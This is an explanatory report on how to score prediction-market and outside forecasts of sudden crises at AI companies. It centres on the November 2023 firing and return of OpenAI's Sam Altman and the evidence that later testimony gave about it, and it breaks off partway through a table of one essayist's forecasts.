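# How well public speculation and prediction markets tracked sudden crises at AI companies

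## How can an outside forecast of a company crisis be scored?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Most of the money goes to sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections, but traders also bet on crises at AI developers (or AI labs), the companies that train frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The best-known crisis began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave almost no reason. He was back within a week. In the meantime, outsiders bet on whether he would return and argued about why he had been fired. Much of the evidence became public far later, some of it in sworn testimony.

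That delay makes it possible to check outsiders' forecasts. Governments and the public see little of what goes on inside AI developers, so an outside signal that reliably flagged trouble would be valuable. Finding out whether one exists requires scoring old forecasts fairly, which is hard, mostly because a person can be "right about OpenAI" in several different ways.

### How bets become a probability

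The standard contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract on a chief executive leaving by the end of the year trades at 10 cents. The buyer puts up 10 cents, the seller puts up 90, and the winner takes the dollar. Someone who puts the chance of a departure at 30% expects to collect 30 cents for every 10 she spends, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts it at 2% sells. The price at which the two sides balance gives the implied probability, which here is about 10%.

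How good is that "about"? Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked it out for several kinds of trader. In their simplest model a trader has wealth $y$, believes the chance is $q$, faces a price $\pi$, and maximises the logarithm of her wealth (a standard way to model moderate caution). She then buys

$$x = y\,\frac{q-\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

contracts, where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales have to cancel out, and with this formula they cancel only when the price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. Other attitudes to risk pull the price away from the average, though usually not far when it lies between 20 and 80 cents. The gap is widest near zero and one dollar. That is awkward for company crises, because a contract on a sudden dismissal will normally sit close to zero until the day it happens, and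 nobody should read much into the difference between 2 cents and 4.

Traders who bet more money have more influence on a market's price, so the price is not an opinion poll. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, found that 86% of election traders on the exchange Kalshi in 2024 were men, and half were under 30. But people with more than 100 trades supplied 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. A small group of active traders can set a sensible price even if the rest bet on the candidates they like.

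Kalshi opened in 2021 as the first fully regulated US exchange for event contracts, according to *Wisdom of Crowds Rise of Prediction Markets* (2026). Its main rival, Polymarket, started in 2020 and runs on a blockchain. Both use real money. On Manifold, people bet play-money points called mana (Ṁ), and any user can open a question.

Studies disagree on whether play money produces worse forecasts. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared a real-money and a play-money exchange over 208 American football games and found no clear difference in accuracy. They suggested that two effects cancel out: real money pays people to look for information, while in a play-money market people can gain wealth, and so influence, only by having been right before. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets*, found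 real money significantly more accurate on events outside sport, a category that includes company crises. Servan-Schreiber still defends play money. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026), he reports that his own play-money market, Hypermind, beat two real-money exchanges on four political upsets of 2016 and 2017. He has an interest in that conclusion, and four events are a very small sample. Manifold's play-money prices are worth considering, but with a little more doubt than prices from a busy real-money market.

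A busy market matters because it has more liquidity, meaning people can trade more without moving the price. In a thin market, one small bet can shift the price, and a wrong price can persist because traders earn almost nothing by correcting it. Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19 cases averaged about $8,000 each, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). A week before the Omicron variant hit, one contract's price implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in a week of December 2021, which they did.

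The last step in scoring is resolution, the decision on how a contract pays out under rules written in advance. "Will he be chief executive on 31 December?" is much easier to resolve than "Why did the board fire him?" On Manifold, the person who opens a question also decides the answer. Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) described a market in which one user let anyone add explanations for Altman's firing. People added near-duplicates, such as dishonesty and manipulation, as separate answers. The creator promised to pay out on every true one, which rewarded vagueness. In a competing market, the answers were mutually exclusive and the creator could split the credit, say 90% to one cause and 10% to another. This is tidier, but the split is still one person's judgement, so the payout does not establish why Altman was fired.

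### The Brier score and calibration

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a way of grading rain forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to shade their real opinion. His score, set out in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), is the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over $N$ forecasts one takes the average:

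$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 10% on an event that happens scores $(0.10-1)^2 = 0.81$; if the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.01. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 3% on German COVID cases scores 0.94, close to the worst possible. (Brier himself added up the errors on "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* recommends the simpler version for yes-or-no events, but published scores come on both scales.)

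The score rewards honesty, and a line of algebra shows why. If a forecaster really believes the chance is $q$ but announces $p$, her expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

She can do nothing about the second term. The first vanishes only when she says what she believes.

Raw Brier scores, where lower is better, mislead badly when events are rare. Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that a chief executive will be gone within the month, across 100 company-months containing one firing. Saying 1% every time gives an average score of 0.0099, which looks superb but reflects no insight. A second forecaster who says 20% in the month of the firing and 1% otherwise has shown real foresight, yet her average improves only to 0.0065. The usual fix is a skill score, which is one minus the forecaster's score divided by a simple baseline's score on the same questions. With the constant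 1% forecast as the baseline, her skill score is about 0.34 and the first forecaster's is 0.

For the same reason, the US weather agency NOAA warns against comparing Brier scores across different samples. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) reports a score of 0.0256 for Polymarket contracts with over $1 million in trading, twelve hours before they resolved. Many outcomes are nearly settled by then, so the score is of little use for judging how accurate a price will be on the first night of a boardroom fight.

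Crane and Strumpf's comparison is sounder because every forecaster faced the same races. In the 2024 presidential contest, four large markets scored between 0.166 and 0.185, better than three polling models, which scored between 0.241 and 0.252 (lower is better). But in 24 House contracts that together drew under $250,000, the FiveThirtyEight model scored 0.192 and Kalshi 0.241. Thin trading is a likely explanation, although heavy trading doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Asterisk found that higher volume was associated with greater accuracy only in markets lasting 90 days or more, and many company crises are over in a week.

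Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events she puts at 70% happen. Testing this takes many events, and the results vary by subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that political prices were too close to 50%. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before resolution corresponded to about an 83% chance. Short-range weather prices were too far from 50%. Le's six subject categories don't include corporate leadership, so we can't simply apply a correction from the study to forecasts about it.

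There are too few crises to show whether a market's forecasts of them are accurate. Suppose a market gave five separate upheavals a 10% chance each, and one happened. If 10% was the right figure for each, the chance of exactly one happening was 33%. If the right figure was 30%, the chance was 36%. The result hardly distinguishes a good market from one that is off by a factor of three. It would take about 100 independent events at 10% to bring the standard error down to three percentage points.

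A single outcome, however dramatic, is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. After the 2024 US election, many people concluded that Polymarket, at about 60% for Donald Trump, had beaten the forecasters at 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* argues that someone who had been 90% sure the 50% camp was right should have dropped only to 88%. The arithmetic is correct, since odds of 9 to 1 multiplied by 0.5/0.6 become 7.5 to 1, or about 88%.

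### Four tasks that people run together

Claims that "the markets called it", or missed it, usually blur four tasks:

- Foreseeing that a crisis will come. This needs a probability on record before the news, and the quiet months count as much as the eventful one.
- Predicting how a crisis will end. The clock starts when the news breaks. There are few possible outcomes and often a natural deadline, so this is the task that suits a market best.
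- Explaining why it happened. The answer may stay in dispute for years, and several causes can be true at once.
- Noticing a safety-relevant internal event that nobody has announced, meaning something inside a developer that bears on the risk from its models: a skipped safety review, a security breach, a broken safety commitment. Usually there is no probability to score, because nobody has thought to ask the question. The useful measure is the detection lag, the time between the event and the first credible public report of it.

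Skill at one of these is weak evidence of skill at the others. A trader can forecast Altman's return very well by watching investors and staff apply pressure in public, yet know nothing about what the board had discovered. Asterisk similarly distinguishes monitoring risks from detecting them. It counted 2,821 markets that track known dangers such as wars and bank failures, and judged many of them useful, but it found no news story that had started from a market price. A story must already be big to attract enough traders for a meaningful price. Kalshi and Polymarket also choose their own questions, and although Manifold's users can open any question they like, someone has to suspect a problem before opening a question about it.

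### Comparing a forecast with later evidence

A fair score depends on the forecast's exact wording, its date and, in a fast crisis, the hour it was made. A price of 80% should be judged differently before a newspaper reports that talks are under way than ten minutes after. The forecast can then be compared with later evidence, giving more weight to the more reliable sources. Sworn testimony and documents from the time are the most reliable, with a slight edge to the documents because witnesses in a lawsuit often have a stake in it. Official findings and reporting with named sources come next, followed by anonymous reporting. Where the good evidence conflicts, the forecast should be left unscored.

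Hindsight is the most familiar problem in scoring forecasts. Once people know the outcome, they see earlier hints as warnings and forget the hints that led nowhere. They also remember forecasters selectively. If fifty commentators each predict the fall of a different executive, one will eventually seem prescient, and people will forget the other forty-nine. Scoring therefore has to count false warnings and failed predictions as well as successful ones.

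A market's opening date also limits what it can test. Of the Manifold markets that Astral Codex Ten collected after Altman's firing, one had been open since September 2023 and so recorded what traders believed beforehand. Others opened only after the news broke. These can test predictions about the cause of the crisis or how it would end, but not whether traders foresaw the firing.

Forecasting platforms often grade their own accuracy. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has called his exchange ["the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now"]. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared forecasts for 25 central-bank meetings and found an average Brier score of 0.126 for Polymarket and 0.102 for a panel of professional forecasters (lower is better). Karvetski works for the company that runs the panel.

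Independent accuracy estimates also disagree with one another. CoinDesk's *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025) reported a data scientist's estimate of 90% accuracy a month ahead. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* (2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign and found accuracy rates of 67% for Polymarket, 78% for Kalshi and 93% for PredictIt, a small exchange that caps bets. Crane and Strumpf, who got their Kalshi data from Kalshi, rank PredictIt behind the other markets for accuracy in that year's presidential race. The studies used different contracts and different measures, and a headline accuracy rate mostly reflects which questions went into it.

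### The Challenger case

Prices may reveal what a company would rather hide, because anyone who knows something can profit by trading on it, and the trade moves a price that everyone can see. Whether insiders at AI companies trade this way is a separate question. The classic supporting example comes from the stock market. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) reconstructs the trading on 28 January 1986, the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded.

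The shuttle exploded at 11:39 a.m., and the Dow Jones wire reported it eight minutes later. Investors began selling shares in the four listed companies that had built or serviced the shuttle's main parts. By 11:52, sellers of Morton Thiokol, which made the solid-fuel boosters, so outnumbered buyers that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in it. Shares in Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell kept trading, fell by 5% to 9%, and then mostly recovered, closing down 2% to 3%. Thiokol closed down 11.86%.

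The next morning, the *New York Times* reported fears of a leak in the fuel tank, which Martin Marietta made. Two weeks later, the physicist Richard Feynman showed in public that the rubber seals in Thiokol's boosters lost their elasticity in the cold. A presidential commission did not officially blame the seals until June.

Thiokol depended on NASA for more of its sales than the other three did, so its shares should have fallen further whoever was at fault. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that this would explain a drop of about 4.5%, well short of the actual 12%. They also found that the $200 million lost in market value that day roughly matched what the accident later cost the firm. They could not find an informed trader. There is no record of sales by Thiokol's reporting insiders that day, although the engineers who knew most had no duty to report their trades. How the information reached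 the share price therefore remains a guess, and the case is famous partly because the market's reaction matched the later findings so closely.

It is also a success at only one of the four tasks, explaining a disaster that the public had already seen. NASA and Thiokol had known about the problem with the seals for at least a year. Thiokol had asked outside engineers for help three months earlier, and its own engineers recommended a delay on the morning of the launch. Maloney and Mulherin looked for signs of these warnings in the share price, trading volume and bets against the stock, both on that day and on the days of earlier launches. They found none, and Thiokol's shares were slightly up just before lift-off.

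## What does later evidence say happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

Four directors fired Sam Altman because they no longer believed what he told them. Three of them have since said so in testimony, and the law firm that investigated the firing reached much the same conclusion. It is less clear whether Altman did everything they accused him of, and some questions still have no public answer. A claim counts as settled here if documents or several witnesses agree on it and nobody in a position to know denies it. Other claims are disputed or unknown.

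OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses people's mental abilities, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. In November 2023 the board's six members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three independent directors who owned no shares in the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a research centre at Georgetown University.

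### From the firing to the return

The main events are settled:

- Friday 17 November: Altman joined a video call from a hotel in Las Vegas, where he was about to watch a Formula 1 race, and Sutskever told him he was out. In Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, as retold in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), Altman asked how he could help. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, became interim chief executive. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, had the story by 3:40 p.m. Eastern time. The board had removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*.
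- Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 November: The remaining directors discussed a merger with a rival, Anthropic. Murati worked to bring Altman back, and late on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, publicly offered Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them a new AI unit of their own. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go, by the count in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati signed first. Sutskever signed too.
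- Tuesday 21 November: The board agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. It was late evening in California and already Wednesday in New York, so some accounts say he was out for four days and others five. Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

Many employees may have signed the letter as a judgment on Altman, but the two best-informed signers, Murati and Sutskever, did not. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported Murati's testimony that she wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She also testified that he had at times deceived her. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Neither withdrew the complaints about Altman's honesty.

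Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Toner was more critical of Murati's part in the reversal, testifying that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realise that she would decide the outcome herself.

### The loss of trust

For months the public had little information beyond the words "not consistently candid". When Toner first spoke publicly, in December 2023, the news was her complaint that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, 2023).

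That month a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, but not the report itself. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing and that the board's statement of 17 November had given its reasons accurately. The directors had thought that removing Altman would ease the company's management problems, and had not foreseen the upheaval. They had also acted in a hurry, and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that they were within their rights to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

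Altman got his board seat back, but according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) pointed out that the investigation's summary did not explain what had destroyed the trust. In a joint statement printed in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), Toner and McCauley hinted at the cause, writing that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

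Toner went further in a podcast interview that May. Fortune (2024) reported her saying that Altman had spent years withholding information from the board, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying". According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's notes on the interview, *OpenAI* (2024), she also said that two executives told the directors in October 2023 that they couldn't trust Altman either, spoke of "psychological abuse" and produced screenshots. By her account in the notes, the directors then kept their discussions from almost everyone because they expected Altman to fight back as soon as he heard. Toner said that Altman could explain away any single incident, but that her complaint was about how many had accumulated.

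Toner repeated this under oath two years later, in a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk that accused the organisation of abandoning its charitable purpose. She testified that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behaviour related to honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026). McCauley told the jury that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

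The claim that the directors acted on a loss of trust is about as settled as a claim about motive can be. Former directors have every reason to stick to that account, but the new board, whose interests ran the other way, published the same basic finding in 2024.

### Sutskever's memo

The two executives were almost certainly Murati and Sutskever, who was also a director. Much of the detail about the weeks before the firing comes from Sutskever's deposition by Musk's lawyers on 1 October 2025.

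Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo after the independent directors asked him to put his concerns in writing and collect supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He later told Musk's lawyer that he had considered termination appropriate. He sent the memo to the three independent directors as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about him "disappear".

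Some of the charges concerned office politics. One was that Altman had told Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever also accused Altman of subtle retaliation after Murati gave him critical feedback. An older grievance was that Altman had neither agreed nor refused when Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have refused outright.

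OpenAI's lawyer then asked where the memo's material had come from. Sutskever said most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had named several colleagues who could confirm or add to the charges, but he had not spoken to them about the memo's claims, and as far as he recalled the directors never discussed doing so. When asked why he hadn't, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

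One claim, disputed at best, shows the risk of relying on secondhand accounts. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had apparently heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Toner repeated the claim in her interview. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, denies that anyone fired Altman. He says Altman had to choose between running the incubator and running OpenAI, and chose OpenAI. Mowshowitz mostly accepts Graham's account but notes that being made to choose is not so far from being fired.

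So the memo is excellent evidence of what the directors had read before they voted, but much weaker evidence of what Altman had done. Murati has since supported part of its account, testifying that her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Sutskever's financial interests, if anything, also make his testimony more credible, because he had little to gain from describing OpenAI's chief executive as a liar. His stake in the company was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, and he believed that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

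Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He did not think it feasible until several directors had left, for unrelated reasons, and most of those remaining were no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". At the trial on 11 May 2026, he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His deposition suggests something slightly different, that he spent a year thinking about the removal and put a memo together late, on request. In both accounts, a board member wanted Altman gone long before the public heard of any trouble. But Sutskever called the final process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

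He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. Various lawyers have copies, but its contents are unknown.

### The charges against Altman, and his answer

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about "the misunderstandings". Luciano-Adams's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (2026) reports that he called the firing "an incredible betrayal". Asked whether people he had done business with had called him a liar, he said he had heard people say so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI's lawyer called Musk's case "character assassination". The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the case was about the charity's mission and money, so the jurors did not have to decide whether the board had been right to fire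 Altman.

Several of the incidents clearly happened, but whether they were misconduct is disputed because Altman denies any intent to deceive. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the best-known example. Toner said the directors learned of it on Twitter, and nobody seems to deny that Altman failed to tell them. This sounds more damning now than it may have then, because OpenAI had framed the launch internally as a "low-key research preview" and the underlying model had been available to developers since March, as commenters in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* pointed out. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* concludes that the claim is true but would be serious only if Altman had broken a rule or expectation set by the board. No such rule has become public. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, who works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of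 four of his children, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about releasing ChatGPT without informing it.

Toner also complained that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* covered this in March 2025 in the fullest press account of the firing, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #12* (2025). Altman said the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons. People dispute whether he was hiding something or had just neglected to mention it.

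The most serious charge is that Altman lied to one director about another. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. According to Hagey, Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board. McCauley had not said that. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley gave sworn testimony about the episode in 2026. I consider the charge well supported, though Altman's general denial covers it.

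Sutskever said in his deposition that he had found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that at one point he supported removing Toner. Altman was therefore not alone in wanting her gone, and the charge concerns only what he said to bring that about. In March 2024 Altman said that he should have handled a disagreement with a former director "with more grace and care".

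### The merger talks with Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI a few years earlier, and their company competed directly with it. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday after the firing, or possibly the Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

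Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. He confirmed at the trial that the talks took place, but the only evidence of the directors' attitudes is his memory of a chaotic weekend. He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her, or what the obstacles were, and both points remain unknown.

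Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. By his account, Toner replied that letting it be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but he did not think this was such a case.

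### How far safety came into it

On the public evidence, it is settled that no alarming product or discovery set off the firing, though Toner's remark could suggest a fight over AI safety. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the directors had not acted because of worries about how safe or secure the products were, how fast the company was moving, or its finances. OpenAI had an obvious interest in publishing that finding, but none of the three directors who testified named a dangerous new model as the reason for the firing. Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about AI risk and thinks Altman deserved to be fired, also concludes that safety was not the motive.

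Safety was also indirectly involved. Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. This is compatible with WilmerHale's finding, because a director with no particular fear about a product may still be unable to oversee its safety if she cannot rely on what the chief executive tells her. In responding to Toner's interview, Taylor cited the review's statement about product safety and did not dispute her specific claims.

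The directors also thought that honesty would matter more as AI improved. McCauley testified about growing doubts over the board's oversight at a time when the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever said at the trial that the way Altman behaved did not help with "any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among such goals.

In one example from Hagey's article, Altman told OpenAI's directors that a safety board the company ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. In another, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors about the breach. These claims are more specific than anything in the 2024 interview, but they come from a newspaper's unnamed sources.

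The best-documented example concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of telling Murati that OpenAI's legal department had exempted the model from safety-board review. The company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, had reportedly not said this. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. "But back then, I thought I knew it." He said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view.

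Murati testified that Altman had told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Musk's lawyer asked an expert on nonprofits to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The expert replied that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, but this exchange is not evidence that Altman did so. What Altman told Murati is disputed, because his general denial conflicts with her sworn account. It is still unknown whether the rules required a review of GPT-4 Turbo and whether one took place.

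## Did anyone outside foresee the firing, or the departures that followed?

No dated prediction of the firing by anyone outside OpenAI is known. Traders could have predicted it on one play-money market, but the price there stayed flat until the day of the firing. Outsiders were better at predicting the departures of 2024, by which time everyone could see who had lost the dispute.

### What traders had priced before 17 November

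A Manifold market on whether Altman would keep his job had been open since September 2023. On Manifold's own site, the price was steady until it collapsed on the day of the firing. When Astral Codex Ten reprinted the graph in December, the price seemed to slide gradually from October to late November, as if traders had sensed trouble, but this was apparently a display bug.

The market was almost certainly Manifold's *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI*, which was about whether he would hold the job at the end of 2024. By September 2024 it had 633 traders and about Ṁ520,000 in bets. Many of the traders probably joined during the crisis, so the group that failed to foresee it was smaller.

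The market's rules said it would still pay out as a yes if Altman left and came back before the end of 2024, as he did. The calm price of October 2023 was therefore a good forecast of the contract's outcome, even though the traders had no idea what was about to happen. Someone who had said 90% that autumn and never updated it would have a Brier score of 0.01, close to perfect. The rules matter to anyone using such a market as a warning system, because this one could register a five-day dismissal only through the panic it caused.

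The real-money exchanges offered no forecast of the firing to check. According to CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023), Polymarket users created their contracts on Altman over the weekend after the firing and built up more than $250,000 in liquidity. Metaculus (2023), a site where people state probabilities without betting, opened a question about OpenAI's next chief executive on 18 November. Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?* (2023) opened on the afternoon of 20 November, three days after the firing. The closest match to a market on the board firing Altman is a question listed beside Manifold's *Will, in a year, the new OpenAI board*. It is about whether the board would fire him "again" in 2024, so it was clearly written after the firing. Traders put the chance of a second firing at 1%.

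This test of foresight therefore relies on a single play-money market with a 15-month horizon, which is fairly clear evidence about this event but weak evidence about prediction markets in general.

### What a careful reader could have known

A sensible forecast starts from how often chief executives leave. At large listed companies, very roughly one in eight leaves in a typical year, and boards force out perhaps 2% or 3% of them. OpenAI was an unusual, unlisted company, so these figures are only a starting point. At those rates, Altman would have had about an 85% chance of staying in the job from September 2023 to the end of 2024, and about a one in 500 chance of being forced out in any particular month.

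Some public information may have justified a higher forecast. Three directors, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, had left the board within a year, and OpenAI had not replaced them. In October, Toner published a paper praising Anthropic's safety practices, which was odd for an OpenAI director.

Both hints had ordinary explanations, since start-ups are often slow to fill board seats and publishing papers is a normal part of academic work. The quarrel that followed Toner's paper was private. An outsider would also have had to guess how the directors would vote, since the three independent directors needed an insider to get a majority. A reader who knew Sutskever only as Altman's co-founder and chief scientist would naturally have expected him to support Altman.

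A better clue was that senior employees at Loopt, Altman's first start-up, had twice asked its board to fire him. An article hinted at this in 2014, but the details only came out in December 2023, a month after OpenAI fired him.

Suppose a reader had taken the hints seriously enough to consider a forced exit five times as likely as usual. Her estimate of the chance that Altman would last until the end of 2024 would have dropped from about 85% to about 73%, and her estimate of the chance that he would be fired in November would have risen to roughly 1%. Her forecast would have been better than the market's, but the firing on the 17th would still have greatly surprised her. I don't think the public evidence supported a much higher estimate.

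The price could have moved further only if someone who knew about the plan had traded or talked. Sutskever had been considering it for at least a year, but he and the few others who knew kept it carefully secret. They were unlikely to risk exposing it for a small gain on Manifold.

Other secrets have leaked through the same site. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety was preparing a one-sentence public statement that AI could pose a risk of human extinction. *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement* describes how a market revealed the statement more than a week early, and how the centre asked Manifold to delete the market. The signatories included Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Because the statement had to be circulated for signatures, it was much harder to keep secret than a plan shared by a few directors.

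### Sutskever's exit

Sutskever had publicly regretted his part in firing Altman, but he did not rejoin the board after Altman returned. The company was "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI", according to a later account in Fortune (2024).

In early December 2023, Manifold traders thought Ilya Sutskever would stay at OpenAI but stop leading Superalignment, its team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was puzzled that they expected him to stop leading the team. Polymarket traders were also confident that he would still have a full-time position at the company on 1 January 2024. Their contract, which paid out if he did, drew 78 traders and $44,000 in volume, with late trades at between 89 and 99.9 cents, according to Struct, a site that tracks blockchain markets.

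That Polymarket contract paid out as a yes. Traders were right that Sutskever would stay until New Year's Day, but he left on 14 May 2024, so any who expected him to stay through the year were wrong. Six weeks is little time for a co-founder to negotiate his departure, so the contract was a poor test of whether he and Altman could keep working together.

The evidence that Sutskever might leave became clearer over the winter. In January, Altman told Axios that he was not sure of Sutskever's exact employment status. A trader posted the remark on Manifold's *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI’s Superalignment team* and asked how Altman could not know. *Sutskever leaving post at Openai* (Metz, 2024) describes "months of speculation" in Silicon Valley before Sutskever resigned, so predicting his exit in the spring took some judgement but was not especially bold.

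(Old prices are easy to misuse here. Metaculus' *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI’s Superalignment team* had 446 forecasters and stood at a seemingly brilliant 1% in October 2024. He had been gone for five months.)

### Branwen's forecasts

The most useful forecasts of the departures came from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who followed the crisis closely on the forum LessWrong. He wrote down seven predictions with probabilities just before OpenAI announced the outcome of the WilmerHale investigation on 8 March 2024. He had three more months of evidence than the traders of early December, including Sutskever's long silence, so a direct comparison would be unfair.

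Branwen (2024), in *An OA update*, gave a 90% chance for Sutskever and 75% for Murati that they would "leave OA or otherwise take on some sort of clearly diminished role" by the end of the year. Murati resigned on 25 September. The whole list looks like this, with lower Brier scores being better:

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman is still chief executive on 1 June 2024 | 85% | He was | 0.02 |
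| The new board includes Altman | 60% | It did | 0.16 |
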